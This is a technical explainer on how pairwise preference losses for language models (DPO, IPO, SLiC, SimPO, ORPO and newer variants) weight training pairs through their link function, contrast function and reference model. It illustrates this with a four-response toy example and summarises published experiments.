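# How the form of a pairwise preference loss affects which model behaviors are suppressed

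## What are the parts of a pairwise preference loss?

A pairwise preference loss is a formula for training a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. The formula computes a single number, the loss, from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two responses. The loss falls as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one, though in some versions only up to a point. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss. Developers use these losses late in training, once a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more useful and to suppress unwanted behavior such as insults, invented facts or dangerous instructions.

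The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) compares 33 methods of preference training, many of which differ from DPO in only one or two pieces of the formula. Those pieces affect how strongly training acts on responses the model gives often and on those it almost never gives. They therefore affect whether an unwanted behavior disappears, only becomes less frequent, or is replaced by another.

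### Tokens, responses and probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. The probabilities sum to one, so any probability one token loses goes to other tokens.

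The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is therefore a sum. With $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the response, $|y|$ for its length in tokens and $\theta$ for the model's adjustable parameters,

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. Given a prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over responses.

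Long responses have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-probability of about −10.5, or a probability of roughly 0.00003. Some losses therefore use length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In this example, the result is the log of 0.9. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this per-token average is no longer a strict probability.

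Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) argue in *SimPO* for normalizing by length because longer responses tend to have lower summed log-probabilities. When the better response is the longer one, a loss that compares these sums forces the model to inflate the probability of long sequences. In their tests on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, removing the normalization cut the length-adjusted win rate from 21.5% to 11.9% for one version of Mistral 7B and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

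Training proceeds by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ lists how fast the loss $L$ rises as each parameter rises, and every step moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ the other way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

To compare the effects of different losses in a simple case, suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, each a single token with its own logit.

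| Response | Quality | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | good | 0.70 | −0.36 |
| C | bad, common | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| N | neutral | 0.099 | −2.31 |
| R | bad, rare | 0.001 | −6.91 |

"Common" and "rare" describe only a response's probability under the current policy, not its quality, so G is also common. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) studied preference losses on the same kind of toy model, with a softmax over three or four responses. Such a model allows exact calculation, but it omits the shared parameters that link responses in a real network.

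### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

The loss is computed on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for winner and loser). A pair is on-policy if the responses come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. In one set-up, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They did this once, before training, so the pairs were fully on-policy only at the first step.

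The source of the pairs can matter as much as the formula. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) compared training a summarizing model on human judgments of other models' summaries with training it on ranked pairs of its own. Training converged with the model's own pairs, but with the human judgments the summaries kept getting longer without reaching a stable length. The difference in measured quality was modest. A ranking model rated the trained model's output above human reference summaries up to 86.2% of the time with its own pairs, and 82.9% of the time with the human judgments, at the best checkpoint.

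To learn from pairs one needs some account of how a preference arises. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, under which every response has a hidden score, its reward $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

A lead of 1 in reward means that raters prefer the response about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. This model is idealized. It cannot represent circular preferences, because each response has a single score, and it does not allow for a rater who declines to choose. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that case in a more general theory of choice.

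Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first trained a separate reward model on the pairs, by minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. They then trained the policy to earn a high reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

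KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

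### From the reward to the DPO loss

DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the best possible policy for a given reward, which takes each reference probability, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. This policy is optimal because the RLHF objective can be rewritten as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$.

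Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a preference probability in terms of policies alone. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and applying the reward model's own loss yields the DPO loss for one pair:

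$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Here $g_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the amount by which the policy's log-probability for a response exceeds the reference model's.

Computing the loss for one pair takes four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Lambert notes that computing the reference values for the whole dataset in advance halves peak memory use. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares training with this loss to supervised learning, since the pairs train the policy directly.

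### Link, contrast and margin

The DPO loss has separable parts, and other losses put something else in one place or another. In general form,

$$L = \ell(m), \qquad m = \big[s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big] - \big[s_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - s_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

The contrast function $s$ turns a response's probability into a score. For DPO, this score is the log-probability. The margin $m$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score. If the loss uses a reference model, the margin also subtracts the same difference computed under that model. The link function $\ell$ turns the margin into the loss. For DPO, it is the logistic loss $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$. The constant $\beta$ could be part of the score instead, but putting it in the link function keeps the contrast function a plain log-probability.

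Several groups have arrived at this decomposition. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly more general form, in which the chosen and rejected responses may have different contrast functions. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) holds the log-probability ratio fixed and varies only the link. It treats each pair as a binary classification problem, in which a positive margin counts as a correct answer and a negative one as an error. The links are then familiar from machine learning. The logistic link is used in logistic regression, the hinge in support vector machines and the squared link in linear regression. The paper requires the link to slope downwards at a margin of zero, so that training at first moves in the right direction.

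They also do without the Bradley–Terry assumption. They prove that, for any link in their family, the policy that minimizes the preference loss is the one RLHF would reach with a reward model trained on the same link. Zhou and colleagues go further and show that any valid choice of reward and loss functions in their framework is compatible with any of its models of human choice. A theory of how people choose therefore does not single out one combination of parts, which leaves the designer free to choose among them. The difference that matters for suppressing a behavior is how each combination moves probability during training.

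"Link function" has a stricter meaning in statistics, where it is the function that maps a predicted probability to the scale on which a model adds up its inputs. In logistic regression, the link function is the log-odds, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ is its inverse. Zhou and colleagues use the term this way, but Gaikwad applies "Link" to the logistic, hinge and squared losses themselves. The looser sense is more convenient for comparing preference losses.

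Reference terms change what a positive margin means. With a reference model, it means the policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one more than it did when preference training began, so the margin starts at zero for every pair. Without a reference model, it means the policy currently gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. In the four-response example, the log-probability margin without a reference model starts at 1.25 for the pair "G over C" and 6.55 for "G over R".

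A positive margin in DPO does not prove that the model prefers the chosen response. Suppose raters prefer N to C, and training raises the probability of N from 0.099 to 0.12 while lowering that of C from 0.20 to 0.18. The margin is now about 0.3, so the pair counts as correctly ordered under DPO, yet the model still answers C more often than N. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability per token in only about half of the training pairs.

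### The general gradient

How a loss moves probability follows from the chain rule. The reference terms are constants, so they vanish on differentiation, and the direction in which gradient descent moves the parameters is

$$-\nabla_\theta L = w \,\big[\, a_w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - a_l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \,\big]$$

with

$$w = -\ell'(m), \qquad a = \frac{\partial s}{\partial \log \pi_\theta}$$

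The pair weight is the size of $w$, the slope of the link at the current margin. It sets how strongly the pair affects the model's update. Normally $w$ is positive, which means that the update increases the margin. Some links have a finite target margin at which $w$ reaches zero, and beyond it $w$ either stays at zero or becomes negative, which reduces the margin. The response weights $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the slopes of the contrast function at the two responses' current probabilities. They determine how the update is divided between raising one response's probability and lowering the other's.

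For DPO, the contrast function is the log-probability itself, so both response weights equal 1. The pair weight is $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at $\beta/2$ for every pair because the margin $m$ starts at zero. The reference model enters the gradient only through $m$ in this pair weight, so it affects how much a pair counts but not the relative weights of the two responses. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simplified version of the method without the pair weight could make the model's output degenerate.

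Other losses fit the same template. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) factors the gradient of its odds-based loss into a term for the whole pair and a weighted difference between the two responses. SimPO weights each response by one divided by its length. Meng and colleagues observe that DPO, by contrast, gives longer sequences larger updates.

Raising $\log p_i$ by gradient ascent raises logit $i$ in proportion to $1 - p_i$ and lowers every other logit $j$ in proportion to $p_j$. For the pair "G over C" in the four-response example, with equal response weights, the probability terms cancel, leaving equal pushes up on G's logit and down on C's. If one step moves each of these two logits by 0.1, the probabilities change as follows.

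| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.700 | 0.734 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.172 |
| N | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| R | 0.00100 | 0.00095 |

N and R are not in the pair, but each loses about 5% of its probability because the total must stay at one. The ratio between them does not change. If the loss weights the two responses in the pair unequally, their effects on the other logits no longer cancel, so those logits change too.

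Over a whole dataset the contributions add up. Let $n(y \succ y')$ be the share of pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response and $y'$ the rejected one, and $w(y,y')$ the corresponding value of $w$. The total coefficient on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is then

$$a(y)\Big[\sum_{y'} n(y \succ y')\, w(y,y') - \sum_{y'} n(y' \succ y)\, w(y',y)\Big]$$

How hard training directly pushes an output therefore depends on three quantities: how often it appears in pairs, the weights of those pairs, and its own response weight. If both responses in every pair are drawn independently from the example policy, for instance, C appears in 36% of pairs and R in 0.2%. A loss can offset or amplify this difference only through the two weights.

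### The main losses side by side

The following table describes five widely used losses in these terms. DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed, use a reference model. SimPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF (SLiC for short), which Zhao and colleagues proposed, do not. ORPO compares odds, $P/(1-P)$, where $P$ is the length-normalized probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$. A supervised term is an ordinary training loss that raises the log-probability of a given text, regardless of the margin.

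| Loss | Link function $\ell(m)$ | Contrast function $s(y)$ | Reference model | Supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic: $-\log \sigma(\beta m)$ | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | yes | no |
| IPO | squared: $\left(m - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$ | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | yes | no |
| SLiC | hinge: $\max(0, \delta - m)$ | $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | no | yes |
| SimPO | logistic with offset: $-\log \sigma(\beta m - \gamma)$ | $\frac{1}{\lvert y \rvert} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ | no | no |
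| ORPO | logistic: $-\log \sigma(m)$ | $\log \frac{P}{1-P}$ | no | yes |

The developer chooses the constants $\tau$, $\delta$ and $\gamma$. SLiC's $\delta$ and IPO's $1/(2\tau)$ are target margins in the sense defined above. Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a target reward margin too, but it only shifts the logistic curve, which still slopes downwards at every finite margin.

The names in the table don't always refer to the same formula. Tang and colleagues use "SLiC" for a hinge loss with reference terms and no supervised term. Zhao and colleagues include a supervised term whose target is either human-written or the model's own best-ranked output, while Meng and colleagues, in their comparison of losses, use the chosen response as the target. Gorbatovski and colleagues add a scaling factor $\beta$ to ORPO and move its supervised part into a separate earlier stage. A result for "ORPO" or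 "SLiC" may therefore apply to a different formula from the one in the original publication.

Gaikwad's procedure classes SimPO and ORPO as equivalent, meaning that they rank responses identically and lead to the same optimal decisions. Log-probability and log-odds rank responses in the same order because both rise with probability. But they rise at different rates, and that rate is the response weight, so two losses that are equivalent by Gaikwad's test can still give quite different weights to a common output such as C.

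## How does the link function decide which pairs are learned from?

When the contrast function is the log-probability, both response weights in the general gradient equal 1, and the update for a single pair is

$$-\nabla_\theta L = w(m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big], \qquad w(m) = -\ell'(m)$$

The link function affects the gradient only through the weight $w(m)$. Replacing a logistic link with a hinge or squared one leaves the bracketed term unchanged, so for a given pair, every link moves the model along the same line. The link determines how far the model moves along that line and reverses the direction if $w(m)$ turns negative past a target margin.

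*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a family of losses it calls Bregman preference optimization. It uses the ratio $R = e^{-\beta m}$, which equals 1 at the start of DPO training and shrinks as the margin grows. For every loss in the family, the gradient on one pair is a positive number $G(R)$ times $\nabla_\theta R$. Since $\nabla_\theta R = -\beta R\,\nabla_\theta m$, the pair weight is $\beta R\,G(R)$. For DPO, $G(R) = 1/(1+R)$, so the weight is the familiar $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. The paper adds that the weights can still change the direction of the gradient over a batch, because the batch gradient sums over many pairs whose gradients point in different directions.

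### How steep the common links are

Links are easiest to compare as functions of the scaled margin $z = \beta m$. The last four columns of the table give each link's downward slope at four values of $z$. Multiplying this slope by $\beta$ gives the pair weight.

| Link | Loss | Downward slope | $z=-3$ | $z=0$ | $z=2$ | $z=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | $\sigma(-z)$ | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
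| Hinge (SLiC) | $\max(0, 1-z)$ | 1 below $z=1$, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | $(z-1)^2$ | $2(1-z)$ | 8 | 2 | −2 | −8 |
| Exponential | $e^{-z}$ | $e^{-z}$ | 20.1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0, 1-z)^2$ | $2\max(0, 1-z)$ | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1+e^{z})$ | $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.007 |

The hinge and squared rows match the earlier SLiC and IPO formulas, up to a constant factor, when $\delta = 1/\beta$ and $2\tau = \beta$. Both losses have their target at $z = 1$.

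The model has already learned a pair with $z = 5$. The logistic and exponential links still push $z$ up, but with less than 2% of their starting force. The hinge link doesn't push it at all. The squared link pushes $z$ down as hard as it pushes $z$ up for a pair at $z = -3$. If the pair is "G over C" from the four-response example, the squared link raises the bad response C again.

The constant $\beta$ determines how much a model must change before these effects matter. At $\beta = 0.1$, reaching $z = 2$ requires the chosen response to become about 485 million times more probable relative to the rejected one. This is a change of only 0.2 in log-probability per token over a 100-token response, but it is enormous for the single-token responses in the example. Even cutting C's probability a hundredfold relative to G's would lower the logistic slope only from 0.50 to 0.39.

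The absolute size of the slopes matters less than their ratios. A developer can offset a common factor with the learning rate, and optimizers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, offset much of it automatically. The ratios between pairs remain and can change the outcome. Suppose that partway through training a batch holds one pair "G over C" at $z = -3$ and three copies of "C over R" at $z = 0$. The first pair pushes C's logit down and the other three push it up. The net push is $3 \times 0.50 - 0.95 = +0.55$ with the logistic link, $+2$ with the hinge, $3 \times 2 - 8 = -2$ with the squared link, and about $-17$ with the exponential. No pair contains N, so its logit doesn't change. These four pairs therefore make C more likely relative to N under the logistic and hinge links, and less likely under the squared and exponential links.

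### Hard pairs and mislabeled pairs

A strongly negative margin can mean that the model has not yet learned a pair, or that the pair is mislabeled and the model has correctly learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data. A link function depends only on the margin, so it gives both kinds of pair the same weight. Disagreements about the best shape for a link function come mainly from different assumptions about which kind of pair produces these margins.

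Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power*, assume the labels are right. They study classifiers that must score positive examples above negative ones, which involves the same pairwise losses but no preferences between texts. In their account, a good link produces larger updates for worse errors and no update once a pair is safely in order. Of the logistic, exponential, squared, hinge and squared hinge links, only the squared hinge does both, with updates that grow in proportion to the error. The logistic slope levels off for severe errors, the exponential link can concentrate nearly all of the update on a few extreme pairs, and the squared link keeps adjusting pairs that are already well separated.

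They object to the hinge because it can leave the worst errors uncorrected. When every pair in a batch is short of the target, the hinge gives each pair a weight of 1, so the update is the average over the positive examples minus the average over the negative ones. If that average direction does little for the worst errors, the hinge has no other term that could correct them. The squared hinge has such a term because its weights vary with the size of each error.

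Preference data often contain incorrect labels. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, cite reports that more than 25% of the feedback in Anthropic's widely used dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues (Anthropic HH) is inconsistent. They calculate how far a small share of flipped labels moves the trained model in the extreme case where the model is certain that the label is wrong. Under DPO, the influence of these labels levels off at a constant above zero because the logistic slope never exceeds 1, while under IPO their influence has no upper limit. Their loss, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the DPO gradient of a flipped pair by a power of $\sigma(z)$, which reduces the pair's influence to zero.

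The sigmoid link in the table has a similar shape. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, recommend it because it is symmetric, meaning that $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is a constant $K$. If annotators flip a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon K$$

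This is the original loss scaled down, plus a constant, so the same model minimizes both as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The logistic link lacks this property.

The idea was first tested on pairs of handwritten digits, where a network had to learn that the larger digit wins. With clean labels, the logistic link reached 89.8% accuracy and the sigmoid 91.2%. With 40% of labels flipped, the logistic link fell to 58.3%, the sigmoid to 68.8%, and the hinge to 57.6%, while a ramp loss, which is flat on both sides of a sloping middle, reached 70.8%. In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on 20,000 preference pairs, and GPT-4o-mini compared its answers with reference responses. On the UltraFeedback dataset, flipping 40% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate from 60.3% to 55.5% and that of the sigmoid version from 63.3% to 60.7%. DPO's drop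 was much smaller than the logistic link's drop on the digits. Training time is a likely reason, since the digit network trained for 100 epochs and could memorize wrong labels, while the language model saw each pair once.

This robustness also makes stubborn behavior harder to suppress. At $z = -3$ the sigmoid slope is 0.05, half of what it is at $z = 2$. If the labels are right, the model therefore learns little from the pairs it gets most wrong. How often this happens depends on the pairs' initial values of $z$, which the reference model determines.

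### Where the reference model places a pair

Every pair starts at a margin of zero if the loss uses a reference model, and at the policy's log-probability difference between the two responses if it doesn't. The next table gives the starting slopes in the four-response example at $\beta = 1$, with a target of 1 for the hinge and squared links. The last row is a mislabeled pair.

| Pair | Starting margin without reference | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
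|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any pair, with reference | – | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| G over C | 1.25 | 0.222 | 0 | −0.5 |
| G over R | 6.55 | 0.0014 | 0 | −11.1 |
| N over C | −0.70 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.4 |
| R over G | −6.55 | 0.999 | 1 | 15.1 |

With the reference model, DPO gives equal weight to the pairs "G over C" and "G over R", although the model produces the bad output C one time in five and the bad output R one time in a thousand. Without the reference model, the logistic link gives "G over C" about 156 times the weight of "G over R". Training then mostly suppresses C, which users see more often, and has little effect on R.

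The hinge without a reference gives both pairs zero weight. A target of 1 requires G to be only 2.7 times as likely as C, and G is already 3.5 times as likely, so the loss does not lower the probability of C, a bad response, from 0.20. A high enough target would lower it. The squared link initially raises the probability of R, because the margin between G and R is 6.55, far above the target.

Removing the reference also gives mislabeled pairs more influence. The wrong label "R over G" then starts with 700 times the logistic weight of the correct "G over R", so one annotation error could cancel hundreds of correct labels. With the reference, both labels start with equal weight.

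The difference is smaller when the two responses in a pair start out about equally likely. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compares the reference model's log-probability differences on the original UltraFeedback responses and on responses the model had generated itself. The on-policy pairs had differences closer to zero on average, with less spread. For such pairs, removing the reference moves the starting points only a little.

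A developer can also choose something between the two versions. Cho's *Continued musing on DPO* gives the reference terms their own coefficient. If $k$ is the ratio of that coefficient to $\beta$, the starting margin is $(1-k)$ times the policy's log-probability difference. Setting $k = 0$ removes the reference, and $k = 1$ gives DPO. When $k$ is above 1, pairs that the initial model already orders correctly start with negative margins and receive the most weight, while pairs where it prefers the worse response start with positive margins and receive little.

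When policy and reference coincide, the logistic loss used in ordinary DPO is $\log 2$, about 0.69, and its slope is half of the maximum. Cho also suggests that ordinary DPO learns very little at first because its loss is close to zero at that point, but this is true of the hinge he uses for illustration, which has its target at zero, and not of the logistic loss.

When every pair starts at zero, all pairs have equal weight at the first step, whatever the link, so the gradient summed over the dataset also points the same way for every link in the first table. Differences between links appear only as the margins spread out. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, consider this early uniformity wasteful, since other research on training has found gains from weighting examples unequally. They train a model once with DPO or SimPO, then start again from the original model with the trained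 one as the reference. A pair whose scaled margin rose by 2 in the first run now starts at $z = -2$ with a slope of 0.88, while a pair whose margin fell by 2 starts at $z = 2$ with a slope of 0.12.

On versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, this second run added an average of 2.5 points to the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.6 points on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to giving easier pairs more weight and conflicting ones less. This weighting is useful if the conflicting pairs are mislabeled. But if they reflect an unwanted behavior that the first run failed to change, the second run initially does less to suppress it.

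### What the shape near zero predicts

As long as the policy stays close to the reference, two numbers describe a smooth link. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a margin of zero:

$$\ell(z) \approx \ell(0) + \ell'(0)\,\beta m + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''(0)\,\beta^2 m^2$$

The derivatives are with respect to $z$. The first-order term rewards a larger margin, which is how the policy learns the preference. The second-order term penalizes any nonzero margin, which keeps the policy near the reference. To second order, every smooth link behaves like the squared link with $\beta$ multiplied by $|\ell''(0)/\ell'(0)|$. That ratio is 1 for the squared and exponential links and 1/2 for the logistic link. By this estimate, DPO needs twice the $\beta$ of IPO for the same restraint. The estimate fails for the hinge, which is linear near zero and whose restraint comes from the corner at the target.

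Further out, the tail of the curve takes over. The logistic and exponential links keep increasing the margin with a fading push, and the hinge and squared links stop or reverse it. (When raters always prefer the same response, the first group has no finite stopping point, which was the original argument for IPO.)

To test these predictions, Tang and colleagues trained summarizing models with six links: the logistic, hinge, squared, exponential, squared hinge and Savage losses, where the Savage loss is $1/(1+e^z)^2$. They used a model with 11 billion parameters as the true measure of quality. For each link they tried a range of $\beta$ values, trained for 20,000 steps and evaluated the policy every 2,000. As the policies moved away from the starting model, their win rate first rose and then fell. The curves for the different links looked much alike, with peaks of similar height at a similar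 distance from the starting model.

The squared and squared hinge links did best with $\beta$ near 1, and most of the others near 10. The direction of this difference fits the theory, but its size does not fit the expansion, which predicts a factor of two for the logistic link and no difference for the exponential. The tails explain the difference better, since the two links that did best at a low $\beta$ are also the ones that pull back or stop. At high $\beta$, these two also kept the policy closest to the starting model, with the hinge in between. The best $\beta$ also depends on the evaluation. In a separate test on 2,000 summaries, with a prompted PaLM 2 model as judge, all the links did best with $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1 and performed about equally well.

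Even a strong link applies its penalty only to responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence in the original RLHF objective averages over responses drawn from the current policy. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence has the same form as that of the squared penalty, but with the policy's own samples in place of the dataset's. In their language model runs, the penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the policy was near its starting point and diverged further away. A link that stops or reverses at a target margin therefore limits the change on each training pair, but the policy can still drift on responses outside the data.

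### Why curvature matters in long runs

*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) studies how close a trained policy comes to the best one its loss could produce. When training ends with a loss slightly above the minimum, the margins must be nearly right if the loss curves steeply around its minimum. If the loss is almost flat there, quite different margins give nearly the same loss, so the policy may be far from the best one.

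Their theorem turns this into an upper bound on the KL divergence between the ideal policy and the trained one. The bound tightens as the curvature of the loss grows, and loosens if the training data cover the ideal policy's responses poorly. The squared link has the same curvature everywhere, while the logistic link's curvature with respect to $z$ is $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z)$, which falls exponentially as margins grow. However, the theorem assumes that some available policy matches the preferences exactly. This assumption favors the logistic link, because the preference model that suits the squared link is, as Agarwal and colleagues concede, less realistic than Bradley–Terry.

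The experiments compared the logistic and squared links on summaries of Reddit posts, using a T5 model with 770 million parameters and a prompted Gemini 1.0 Ultra as judge. Each link ran with and without a reference model, with $\beta$ chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. The logistic versions improved quickly, peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed. The squared versions improved at a similar rate and stayed near their peak. Removing the reference model made the squared version slightly but consistently worse. The logistic version did slightly better without a reference model early on and better with one after about 5,000 steps, but by then both variants were producing poor summaries.

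| Link | Reference model | Average margin at end of training | Curvature there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | yes | 73.2 | 0.00066 |
| Logistic | no | 72.9 | 0.00068 |
| Squared | yes | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Squared | no | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The logistic runs used $\beta = 0.1$, so a margin of 73 is a scaled margin of 7.3, where the slope has fallen to about 0.0007. The margins had grown beyond a safe range even though the push to widen them weakened as they grew. The log-probabilities of both responses also dropped sharply, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect this drop caused the collapse.

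This is compatible with the similar curves that Tang and colleagues found, despite the apparent contradiction. Those curves pool many checkpoints and values of $\beta$, including higher values than Agarwal and colleagues tried, and they also bend downwards when a policy moves too far. With a well-chosen $\beta$ and early stopping, a logistic run can reach about the same peak as a squared one. On this evidence, the advantage of the squared link is that it tolerates training for too long.

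### Links from new families and from automated search

The classical links all give less weight, zero or negative weight to a pair once its margin is large. Kim and colleagues derived one that can do the opposite. Their scaled Basu's power divergence (SBA) has a parameter $\lambda$ and, with the scaling they chose so as to match DPO at the start, a pair weight of

$$\frac{\beta}{4}\Big(e^{-(\lambda+1)z} + e^{\lambda z}\Big)$$

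At $\lambda = -0.5$, the weight is close to DPO's for moderate margins. For any $\lambda$ above zero, the second term grows with the margin. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the slope is 0.50 at $z = 0$, 0.69 at $z = 2$ and 3.0 at $z = 5$, so a pair gains influence as the model learns it. If raters always agree on a pair, the loss has no lower limit.

Higher values of $\lambda$ nevertheless helped up to a point in dialogue tests with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the SBA version beat the dataset's preferred responses 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and its answers were also more varied. On AlpacaEval 2, an SBA version trained from Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 55.9%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. Most of that gap comes from SimPO, whose scores this version used and which reached 53.7% on its own. Neither test measures how the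 extra weight on learned pairs affects a behavior that the model has not yet dropped.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, left the choice of link to a search. GPT-4 proposed a loss as computer code, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with it, and GPT-4 received the resulting score on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, before making its next proposal. After about 100 losses they singled out one that did well across several tasks and named it DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic and exponential links:

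$$\ell(z) = \big(1 - \sigma(z/0.05)\big)\log(1+e^{-z}) + \sigma(z/0.05)\,e^{-z}$$

The gains were small. DiscoPOP scored 7.916 out of 10 on MT-Bench, and DPO scored 7.888. On AlpacaEval 2, DiscoPOP won 13.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 11.2%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. DiscoPOP scored slightly below DPO on summarization.

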